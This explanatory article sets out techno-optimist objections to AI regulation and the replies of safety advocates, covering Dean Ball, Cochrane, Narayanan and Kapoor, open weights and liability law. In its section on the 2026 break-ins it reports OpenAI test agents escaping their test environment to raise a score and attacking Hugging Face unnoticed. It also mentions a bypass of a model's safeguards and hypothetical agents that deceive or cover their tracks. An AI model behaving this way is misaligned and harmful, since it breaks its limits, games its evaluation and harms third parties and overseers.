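# Techno-optimist scepticism about AI regulation: the objections, the exchanges with safety advocates, and the proposals sceptics accept or reject

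## Who the regulation sceptics are and what they dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and official duties that apply to AI systems or to the companies that build and use them. Arguments about it multiplied after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Members of Congress and legislators in several American states have since proposed rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Much of the opposition has come from people who like the technology, and some of it from people who expect AI to overtake human intelligence within twenty years.

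A regulation sceptic opposes most of the AI-specific rules proposed so far, whatever they expect AI to become, though nearly every sceptic accepts a few of them. A techno-optimist expects new technology, if left largely free, to make people better off. A safety advocate wants binding measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The labels can overlap, since many safety advocates expect AI to cure diseases and would call themselves optimists about everything except catastrophic risk.

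Much of the dispute is about whether rules should apply before or after harm occurs. An ex ante rule imposes a duty that someone must meet before acting, such as the health inspection a restaurant must pass before it opens. An ex post rule imposes a penalty or liability after harm has happened, as when a dog bites a neighbour and the owner has to pay the medical bill. Sceptics tend to prefer ex post rules because a court looking at an accident knows what went wrong, while an official writing rules in advance has to guess. Safety advocates reply that some harms leave nobody worth suing. Dean Ball, an American policy writer and sceptic, conceded this point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. "The terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them," he joked, and added that AI companies do bear some responsibility for preventing such harms.

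### Two questions that people run together

Views on AI regulation depend on two separate questions. The first is how capable AI will become, and how soon. The second is whether legislators and agencies can know enough, and stay independent enough of the companies, to write rules that do more good than harm. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful may therefore still oppose regulation, and someone who thinks the industry is overselling an ordinary product may support it.

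People combine expectations about AI with views on regulation in every possible way. Ball expects superintelligence, meaning AI that is robustly better than people at all cognitive work, and distrusts most of the proposed rules. The economist John Cochrane expects AI to raise productivity by a large amount but in a familiar way, and he also thinks regulators would do their job badly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of superintelligence altogether, yet they are more comfortable with regulation than Ball or Cochrane. The typical safety advocate expects very powerful AI and thinks government can do something useful about it. People who distrust government can also reach different conclusions about policy. Someone who thinks officials will never manage detailed technical rules might prefer an international pause on AI development, because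 stopping everything requires less expertise.

### The main groups of sceptics

The loudest sceptics are accelerationists, who want to speed up technological development deliberately, and several of them invest in technology. One of these investors is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its funds hold stakes in technology companies, so light rules would suit his business as well as his beliefs. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth must come from technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while everyone else gets the other 98%. By that estimate, anyone who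 slows AI down takes something from the whole public, and Andreessen calls the deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also names the precautionary principle as an enemy and blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. The principle holds, roughly, that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe.

The Nordhaus figure describes ordinary inventions, so it is decent evidence that delay is usually expensive but much weaker evidence about the single very bad outcome that safety advocates fear. The manifesto does not address that possibility separately; "existential risk" appears only in a list of slogans that Andreessen holds responsible for demoralising society. He had addressed it a few months earlier in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he argued that AI "doesn't have goals". He wrote the essay because he thought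 a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Andreessen therefore expects both what he calls an "intelligence takeoff" and a machine that remains a tool, and his position depends on both claims. He also opposes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that cover them to their own advantage. This puts him at odds with any large AI company that asks for a licensing system.

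Classical liberals object to AI regulation because of their general views about government. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, that anyone who wants to stop them should bear the burden of proof, and that society can deal with problems if they appear. He wrote this eight years before ChatGPT, and his argument doesn't rely on forecasts about language models. How well it applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles earlier technologies.

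Cochrane applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024). He argues that the people in charge failed to foresee how new technologies, from the printing press to the internet, would change society. Today's regulators, he says, have no better information and are also open to capture by industry. In his view, rules about what AI systems may say come close to censorship and so could harm the democracy they are supposed to protect. He regards the fear of mass unemployment as an old one that has been wrong before, and would rather rely on competition and the rule of law. The essay mainly addresses worries about politics and jobs, and says less about dangers such as engineered viruses.

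Writers on progress, who study why living standards rose and how to keep them rising, are harder to classify. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* in 2023 for readers inclined to side with the techno-optimists, and told them to stop dismissing the risks. He argues that safety is itself a product of progress. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. People learned from such disasters only after someone had been hurt, and he thinks testing before release is, on the whole, an improvement. His argument doesn't depend on misaligned AI, since ordinary software bugs could cause disasters once AI runs power plants and cargo ships.

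Crawford's opinion of safety institutions keeps him close to the sceptics. He says that excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments, and that people with sincere worries attract allies who only want to block competitors. His oldest example is a commentator in 1820s Britain who wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, before any passenger locomotive service existed. He fears that an agency required to approve every AI system would end up approving none. He prefers the US Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, under which testing and deployment have advanced in small steps.

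Tyler Cowen, an economist who also writes on progress, is more fatalistic than Crawford, who thinks engineers can find and fix the dangers. In *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* (March 2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where a change this large will lead, just as nobody could when printing began. He was as sceptical of confident predictions of doom as of optimistic ones. He doubts that anybody can list the dangers, but he would go ahead with AI anyway.

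Narayanan and Kapoor share the doubt about prediction but make a different argument. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and restated it later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They admit that the word "normal" misleads people, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. They argue that before a more capable model can change society, companies must turn it into products, users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws must adapt, each at its own pace. Because benefits and harms arrive with deployment, they think policy should concentrate there. They also think that, because the bottlenecks lie outside the technology itself, this process would not change much with faster progress in the laboratory or even with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more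 capable AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy built around resilience, the capacity to absorb and respond to harms that nobody predicted. The 2025 essay still supports government action, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise inside the state. They also report many points of agreement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, and regard common ground on policy as more important than agreement about the future. They belong among the sceptics mainly because they oppose measures that only make sense if superintelligence is close. A safety advocate who thinks it is close will see a serious weakness in their position, and they concede something similar, saying that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong.

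### Dean Ball: expecting superintelligence, opposing most rules

Ball is a useful test case because he accepts much of what safety advocates say about the technology. LatestLY's *Who Is Dean Ball?* (2026) records that he held research posts at the Mercatus Center and the Hoover Institution, both centres of free-market thinking. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House, where he was the main staff writer of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's statement of AI policy, published that July. He then went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. On 6 July 2026 he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a new team that works on frontier AI policy.

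In *That Untravell'd World*, his announcement of the move, Ball says that the team will draft proposals for legislation and work on OpenAI's internal governance. Most of the rules in dispute would bind OpenAI, so he now has a professional stake in the outcome. He says that nobody at the company will approve or edit his personal writing, and that he would have refused the job otherwise. He also says that he may be unable to comment on litigation or confidential plans, and that he doesn't expect to differ starkly from OpenAI's leadership. He remains a nonresident senior fellow at the think tank, and Leigh Bureau's speaker profile, *Dean Ball*, lists a policy fellowship at Fathom, which promotes private auditing of AI developers.

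Ball's best-known statement of his views is an 80,000 Hours interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 24 September 2025, nine months before the OpenAI job. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, "maybe 90%". He thought a general version would most likely take five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. He rejected the idea of a nearly godlike machine that transforms the world overnight. Some problems need access to the physical world, he said, and equipment is replaced slowly; the United States has nuclear submarines that are not due to retire until the 2050s.

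Ball also thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a model would go rogue and turn on humanity. He argued that an AI that wanted power would do best by making a great deal of money, because the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, war is expensive and destroys value, and more intelligent agents tend to look for exchanges that benefit both sides. Wiblin objected that countries might hand military decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, and the system would then already control the weapons. Ball replied that when he worked in government, the difficulty was getting the armed forces to use AI at all.

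That is a fair description of 2025, but weak evidence for a 20-year forecast. The argument from commerce also has a gap, because trade is attractive only while the other party has something worth buying. A later incident also fits the argument poorly. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's own test agents went rogue and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The attack exposed the platform's internal infrastructure. This falls far short of making AI an enemy of humanity, but the agents harmed another company and did not engage in positive-sum exchange with it.

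Wiblin said in the interview that belief in loss of control is probably the best predictor of a person's views on AI governance. Ball fits this pattern, which makes him a less clear test case, because some of his scepticism about regulation may come from his optimism about AI rather than his opinion of government.

Only some of it, though, because he is not optimistic about everything. He called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" in the course of explaining what frightens him, which is that people could lose their place in the world while every model behaves well. He is confident that national output will be far higher in 2040. But the link between output and human wellbeing, he argued, has depended on a balance between capital and labour that AI could upset. If AI does nearly all cognitive work better, a few people may live off rents from whatever chokepoints they own, and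 the rest may be left with care work, religious practice or sex work. His precedent is the agricultural revolution, which on one reading of the evidence left people shorter and worse nourished than the hunter-gatherers before them. (Ball noted that historians dispute this.)

Wiblin asked how someone with these fears can oppose most attempts to govern AI. Ball replied that nobody yet understands the technology or its economics well enough, and that an ambitious rule made now could lock society into the outcome he fears. He does not object to the state in general, and thinks government is well suited to rare catastrophes that markets and insurance handle badly. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later.

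By June 2026, when Dean Ball spoke to Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he was worried about AI companies' internal use of new models. He thought the most consequential decisions, including those about recursive self-improvement (RSI), might come before any public release, so rules that take effect at release would miss them. He expected RSI to be gradual but still wanted caution. In an October lecture at Harvard, reported by The Harvard Crimson, he attacked what he sees as his industry's resigned belief that machines will inevitably replace people in running society. He pointed out that unemployment is far lower than people with that belief would once have predicted for today's level of AI. He conceded that he might be wrong, and said many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI start to beat human competitors.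 He also expects AI-related cyberattacks to get worse and much of frontier AI governance to take shape in a crisis.

### The measures in dispute

These are the main American measures and proposals over which sceptics and safety advocates have argued, or over which sceptics have argued among themselves:

- **2024:** SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.
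- **July 2025:** a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate struck from a budget bill.
- **August 2025:** Illinois's ban on AI therapy services.
- **September 2025:** SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier AI developers.
- **December 2025:** New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety and transparency.
- **2026:** Illinois's SB 315, with transparency provisions close to those of California and New York.
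- **2026:** a voluntary federal programme for testing models during the 30 days before release.
- **2026:** federal export controls on frontier models.
- **September 2026:** the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for pacing frontier AI development.

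## The objection that rules come too early

Ball told Wiblin that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write ambitious rules for it. Sceptics who agree on little else make some version of this argument, which has four steps:

1. Regulators cannot yet know which harms AI will cause.
2. People who write rules in ignorance will often get them wrong.
3. Wrong rules tend to stay in force.
4. Government should therefore wait until harms appear, and then react.

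The argument for delaying rules holds only if society can survive and repair whatever goes wrong in the meantime. Sceptics seldom state this assumption outright, and safety advocates direct most of their replies at it.

### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* is the classic account of what officials cannot know. He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place and moment that no planner could collect. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without having to know why. A planner who replaced all those decisions with his own would lose most of the knowledge behind them.

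Ball made a similar argument about AI in June 2026. He told The Cognitive Revolution that society is "a kind of information processing system" in which everybody works out, in parallel, how to handle each new capability. He thinks policy becomes brittle when a few officials with little context make those decisions for everyone.

Hayek's reasoning fits some AI questions better than others. No official knows how a particular hospital or repair shop should use a chatbot. But a few teams inside one company may know what an unreleased model could do to a computer network when almost nobody else does. A rule that made the company share that knowledge would spread it, so in that case Hayek's reasoning supports disclosure more than waiting.

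Cochrane questions the foresight of people who want to steer AI. In 2026 hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures signed a statement urging policymakers to act now to understand AI's economic effects and build guardrails to steer it. Tyler Cowen signed despite his doubts about prediction. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Cochrane objected that the signatories admitted their ignorance and then proposed to steer anyway. He recalled earlier alarms about overpopulation and exhausted resources. He said economists' standard test for regulation is to identify a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. In his view, the signatories had not even identified the market failure.

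But ignorance can also be a reason for caution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes the conclusion of Cochrane's 2024 essay, where he cites the economist Daron Acemoglu as an example of the thinking he opposes. Acemoglu agrees with Cochrane that society is too complex for anyone to foresee what a disruption will do, but they disagree about who should bear the risk of being wrong. Acemoglu concludes that people urgently need to pay more attention to what the next wave of innovation could do to democratic institutions.

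Some harms are easier to foresee than others. Ball makes an exception for quantum computing. Mathematicians have very strong reasons to think that a powerful enough quantum computer would break the encryption now in use, so the US government has set standards for replacements before anyone has built such a machine. Ball puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same category, although those threats are more diffuse.

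In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people can predict AI's technical progress better than its social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 forecast what AI would look like in 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate and say he got most of the social ones wrong, as he has conceded. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor think hasn't happened, while few expected chatbots to reinforce users' delusions. The claim that regulators can't foresee harms is therefore strong for AI's effects on jobs, politics and culture, but much weaker for a model's ability to attack computer networks.

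### Wrong rules and how long they last

Ball uses continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills as it works, to show how a rule could go wrong. Developers might achieve it with a much larger working memory, and then existing ways of governing models would need little change. Or they might let a model keep rewriting its own parameters, in which case a model that passed a safety test in January could behave differently by March. In 2025 Ball did not know which would happen, and he didn't want legislators to write a law that assumed either.

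Cochrane also fears path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later alternatives difficult or impossible. Once a rule exists, companies spend money on compliance, agencies hire staff to enforce it, and firms that benefit lobby to keep it. His examples are nuclear power, which he says vague fears shut off for a generation, and genetically modified food, which Europe rejected for about as long. Thierer, arguing for permissionless innovation, similarly warns that if governments make policy around worst cases, the best cases may never arrive.

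Ball also expects advanced AI to change how government itself works, so he questions stretching ageing agencies to cover a technology that may soon make them obsolete. He would rather first see which new institutions become possible. But if something goes wrong in the meantime, only the old agencies will be available to respond.

Legislators can make a rule easier to undo by adding a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. They may still renew it out of habit, without reconsidering it. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

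Another approach is to write a rule that takes effect only when models reach a specified capability. OpenAI has a voluntary version in its safety framework, which commits it to halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safety experts argued that the company had reached that level. OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether it had. Such a rule is of little use if the company it applies to also decides when it takes effect.

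Outside measurement would help legislators decide when to impose rules. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their AI agent leaderboard into an early warning system that alerts people when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects. They describe it as a way to observe the present, so a legislator could tie a legal duty to its warnings without forecasting anything. They caution that crossing a threshold does not always lead to an effect, so some warnings would come early.

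### Whether government can afford to wait

Ball argues for waiting partly because of his view of democracy. He told 80,000 Hours that government is "meant to be reactive", with officials responding to the public's impulses. Having worked in the White House, he also thinks it is very hard for the American government to act any other way.

Wiblin replied that officials who wait until the last minute may not have rules or staff ready in time. If they legislate early, they can see how a law works and revise it, much as a software company releases a product and then fixes it. And since AI keeps changing, there will never be a calm time to draft rules. The argument is weakest on revision, since Wiblin himself granted that governments tend to pass rules and then stop paying attention to them.

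He also asked whether Ball was being irresponsible by keeping his own forecasts out of his policy advice. Ball said that he would bet on them in financial markets, but that a policy affecting millions of people needs more than 60 or 70% confidence. He said he would hold back even if he were emperor of the world, because he distrusts his own intuitions. That makes sense for a ban but less sense for small precautions, which can be worth taking at 60% confidence. Ball seems to agree, as he accepts "small things now".

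Safety advocates point out that waiting is also a decision. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, made this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The reply cites an article Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020 about two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that the world rarely changes quickly and that the frightening forecasts depended on unproven assumptions. The base-raters' method was respectable, but they were badly wrong. The AI Futures team concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety.

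One pandemic cannot show how often early alarms turn out to be right, and the team mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as an alarm that proved false. They also list four problems that people wish an earlier generation had tackled: climate change, the federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. Sceptics could use at least two of these as evidence for their own side. The team's remedy for climate change is nuclear power, which Cochrane thinks fear and regulation held back, and planning rules are one reason cities built too few houses.

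The reply about irreversible harm is stronger. Cochrane's model is aviation, where people fixed problems as they found them. He says no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. Congress began federal regulation of aircraft only in 1926, 23 years after the first flight, and aircraft now need official certification before they carry passengers. Early crashes killed the people on board, and everyone else could learn from what went wrong, but an engineered pandemic might not leave that opportunity.

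A government that waits may still react badly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* that Anthropic understood the order to bar foreign nationals everywhere from using the models, and disabled both for all its customers. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive that his team had got past Fable's safeguards. Officials had waited for a specific problem, but Ball, a sceptic, still complained that they had imposed the controls with about 90 minutes' notice, and thought their reaction mixed a genuine security concern with politics and a poor grasp of frontier AI.

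### Unreliable probabilities and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose early restrictions for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a trustworthy probability must come from either past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or a precise model, as when a poker player calculates odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has either for AI catastrophes, so estimates of existential risk are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

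They combine this with the principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI therefore needs a stronger justification than spending public money on defences against it.

They propose resilience instead of restriction. They reject non-proliferation, the policy of letting only a few actors control powerful models, because they think it leaves society dependent on a handful of systems that could all fail together. In the later guide, they say they should have made clear that resilience also matters for slower and more diffuse harms. Much of the practical work would be on defences outside the AI companies.

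The AI Futures Project team replies that the same reasoning would make nuclear war too speculative to worry about, since estimates of that risk also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower quartile of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The team also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the erosion of social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

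This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a risk because the estimates are poor. It works less well against the principle about liberty, since widely varying estimates are still a weak basis for forbidding something. The team asks in response whether measures against biased AI would pass the same test, because reasonable people dispute those too. Those measures probably wouldn't pass, so Narayanan and Kapoor need to either loosen the principle or give up some rules they like.

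The team also doubts that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. They ask whether a government trying to cut off money to terrorists quickly would prefer to deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is fair for control but not for recovery, because a country with many banks can keep going if one fails.

More seriously, resilience works only against harms that leave something to recover. The team argues that if both attackers and defenders rely on AI systems that nobody can control, there is no defence left to strengthen. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that keeping AI under control, even without first giving it the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They may be right, but they offer resilience as an alternative to relying on predictions, and this answer relies on a prediction that AI can be kept under control.

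### Open-weight models as the hard case

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models. These models are a hard case because either banning or allowing them could commit society to a choice it later regrets.

Ball says he entered AI policy partly to defend open models, and that he was moved most by a worry about concentrated power. If OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, he told Wiblin, that would be "a really big problem for us". He compared this to South Korea, where, by his rough figures, about 30 families own companies that produce about 60% of national output. Open models would let more people build AI, and a ban could entrench the few companies that already can. But he also told Wiblin that open source might turn out to be terrible, and that he didn't know. By June 2026 he was calling himself a "spiritual supporter" of open source,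 though its economics and national security problems had tempered his enthusiasm. He was more hopeful about open models in robotics, because a lawnmower company, for example, is unlikely to train its own frontier model.

The danger on the other side is that nobody can recall a release. An Nvidia-led coalition conceded as much in a July 2026 letter in favour of open models, which admits that published weights pass beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. As Platformer points out, a company whose closed model helps in an attack can suspend the account or call the police. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which did not sign the letter.)

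A ban is easier to reverse than a release. Congress can repeal a ban, though by then the companies it protected will be richer and the developers it drove out may not return. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no legislature can recall them. A temporary delay in the United States would let companies publish next year what they withhold this year, but it would not stop releases elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model that same July, while Trump administration officials were considering sanctions on Chinese models.

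The attack on Hugging Face gave defenders of open models a practical example. Hugging Face tried to use an American model against the intruders, but the model's guardrails got in the way, so it switched to a Chinese one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. If so, this is one of the better examples of how rules made in advance can misfire, because a restriction aimed at attackers made it harder for a company to defend itself.

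It is weaker evidence for open weights in particular. Hugging Face needed access to a capable model, and OpenAI later provided it through a trusted access programme, as Lawfare notes. A company can grant this kind of access without publishing the model's weights. It can also refuse, which raises Ball's worry about power again.

Few people in this debate call for a general ban on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied seeking one. The AI Futures team calls the idea a straw man and says that most attempts to regulate AI for safety have exempted open projects. The team expects AI companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do. The disagreement is about whether these exemptions should ever end.

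The safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He is right if open models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Until then, exempting them does little harm, but legislators need to be able to withdraw the exemption before such a model is released, because afterwards it will be too late.

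### The break-ins of 2026 and what sceptics made of them

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, its models had broken out of the test environment to get a higher score, and OpenAI took several days to notice. Other AI companies have disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments.

Safety advocates thought this settled the matter. One expert asked "What more evidence do we need" in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. In Fortune, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called it a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner, 2026).

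By contrast, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation to AI, as quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). His company was the victim of an AI cyberattack, but it also runs a platform for open models that new rules might burden.

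Investigators have since begun to test his view. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the attack. They object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the managers who set up the test. Conditions were unusually good for an after-the-fact response because the victim survived and the company responsible was rich and had owned up.

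The admission mattered a great deal. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball worked before he joined OpenAI, reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it. The title comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, but the commentary recommends learning from the accidents instead and warns against prohibiting whole categories of experiment.

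The commentary's precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, Carnegie Mellon University announced an emergency response team with four part-time workers. An international network of such teams did not mature until about 2005. This history supports the view that people learn from accidents, but it also shows how slowly they learn. The commentary concedes that AI will not allow two decades for this, and that malicious attackers, unlike OpenAI, will not explain their actions.

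In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November, two other pro-technology writers are also unmoved by fears of doom and say they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They accept that AI is a powerful tool that criminals and states can misuse and that governments as well as companies need to deal with it.

Ball, by then at OpenAI, called the scale of the agents' undetected coordination "exceptionally troubling", but he was more worried about people who would deploy such swarms on purpose. This fits his earlier views, as he had long expected models to develop dangerous hacking ability and had doubted that they would turn on humanity by themselves.

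None of these sceptics said the attack had reversed their view of regulation. Most saw a serious but recoverable accident, the kind their approach handles best. An unrecoverable accident would prove them wrong, but too late for anyone to use the lesson.

Ball had changed his mind earlier, in response to a new capability rather than an accident. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. After trying o1, Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were not far off, and he became more willing to support legislation on catastrophic risk. He also credits conversations with the people behind SB 1047.

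## Whether to regulate the model, the use or the company

Anyone who wants to regulate AI has to decide what the rules will apply to. Model-based regulation applies to models with certain properties, such as the amount of computation used to train them. Use-based regulation applies to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, whichever model they use. Entity-based regulation applies to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending a great deal on AI research.

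Suppose a man with some training in biology gets a chatbot to help him grow a dangerous virus, and then releases it. A use-based rule puts the duty on him. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, whatever software he uses. The police can stop him if they find out in time, but after the release the state can only punish him. His victims could sue him, but he would have almost nothing to pay them with.

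A model-based rule would place duties on the developer before it released the model. The developer might have to test whether the model gives useful help with pathogens, and add safeguards if it does. The state could fine a developer that skipped the tests even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

Under an entity-based rule, a developer would have duties whether or not it was about to release a model. It might have to report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, vet its staff and guard its models against theft. These duties would matter if an attacker used a stolen model that the developer never meant to release.

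These rules don't determine who compensates victims, because fines go to the state. Injured people can seek compensation under tort law by suing whoever wrongly caused the injury. Legislators can combine regulation with tort liability, as California's legislature did in SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from careless developers of very large models.

### The case for regulating uses

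Sceptics who prefer use-based regulation point to existing laws. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster writes his own emails or has a chatbot write them. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law even if software did the sorting. People can also sue over injuries. If the law covers the harm, they argue, developers can experiment without licences or technical standards.

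Sceptics also compare a general-purpose model to a tool, whose maker cannot be responsible for everything people do with it. American courts already treat some products this way. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because its model taught the novice.

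The comparison works less well for the virus. The law treats a seller of explosives differently from a seller of hammers, and a model that can help grow a pathogen resembles explosives, even if most people use it for harmless tasks such as homework. Ball concedes as much when he jokes about suing the terrorist. The attacker has already decided to break the law, so another rule about his conduct would add little, and only someone earlier in the chain can prevent the harm.

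Some risks also arise before anybody uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model could learn during training to deceive people. Its users would be unlikely to notice and might be the people it defrauds.

New use-based laws can also impose heavier burdens than sceptics expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to work, loans or health care. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

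Ball has a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act. He told 80,000 Hours that it amounts to 110 pages of telling companies to do a good job with AI. When companies asked officials what a good job meant, the officials asked the companies what they thought. So the sceptics' case for regulating uses mostly supports enforcing existing laws, and gives much less support to new laws about AI in hiring or banking.

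### Making developers pay

Tort law could give developers a reason to be careful without an official telling them how. Much depends on whether courts apply negligence, which makes a developer pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, or strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains strict liability with a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions.

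Ramakrishnan says that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Victims of the virus attack would therefore have to show that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution, such as running a standard test of whether the model helps with pathogens. Under strict liability, they would still have to show that the model helped cause the attack, but not that the developer made a mistake.

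Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability because he thinks courts judge care too narrowly. When the driver of a large car hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to check similarly whether an AI company used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm either way, so it would need to consider for itself whether to build the system.

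He also argues that liability suits a field in which experts disagree, because companies pay for harm once it happens and nobody has to settle in advance how dangerous AI is. This should appeal to sceptics who think officials know too little to write rules.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody would otherwise be liable. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to prove a specific lapse by the developer. The bill would make the developer liable if a person who did the same things would have been, but only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen what the agent did. It would not help the victims of the virus, because that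 user intended the harm. To hold the developer liable, they would need courts or legislators to treat building advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite.

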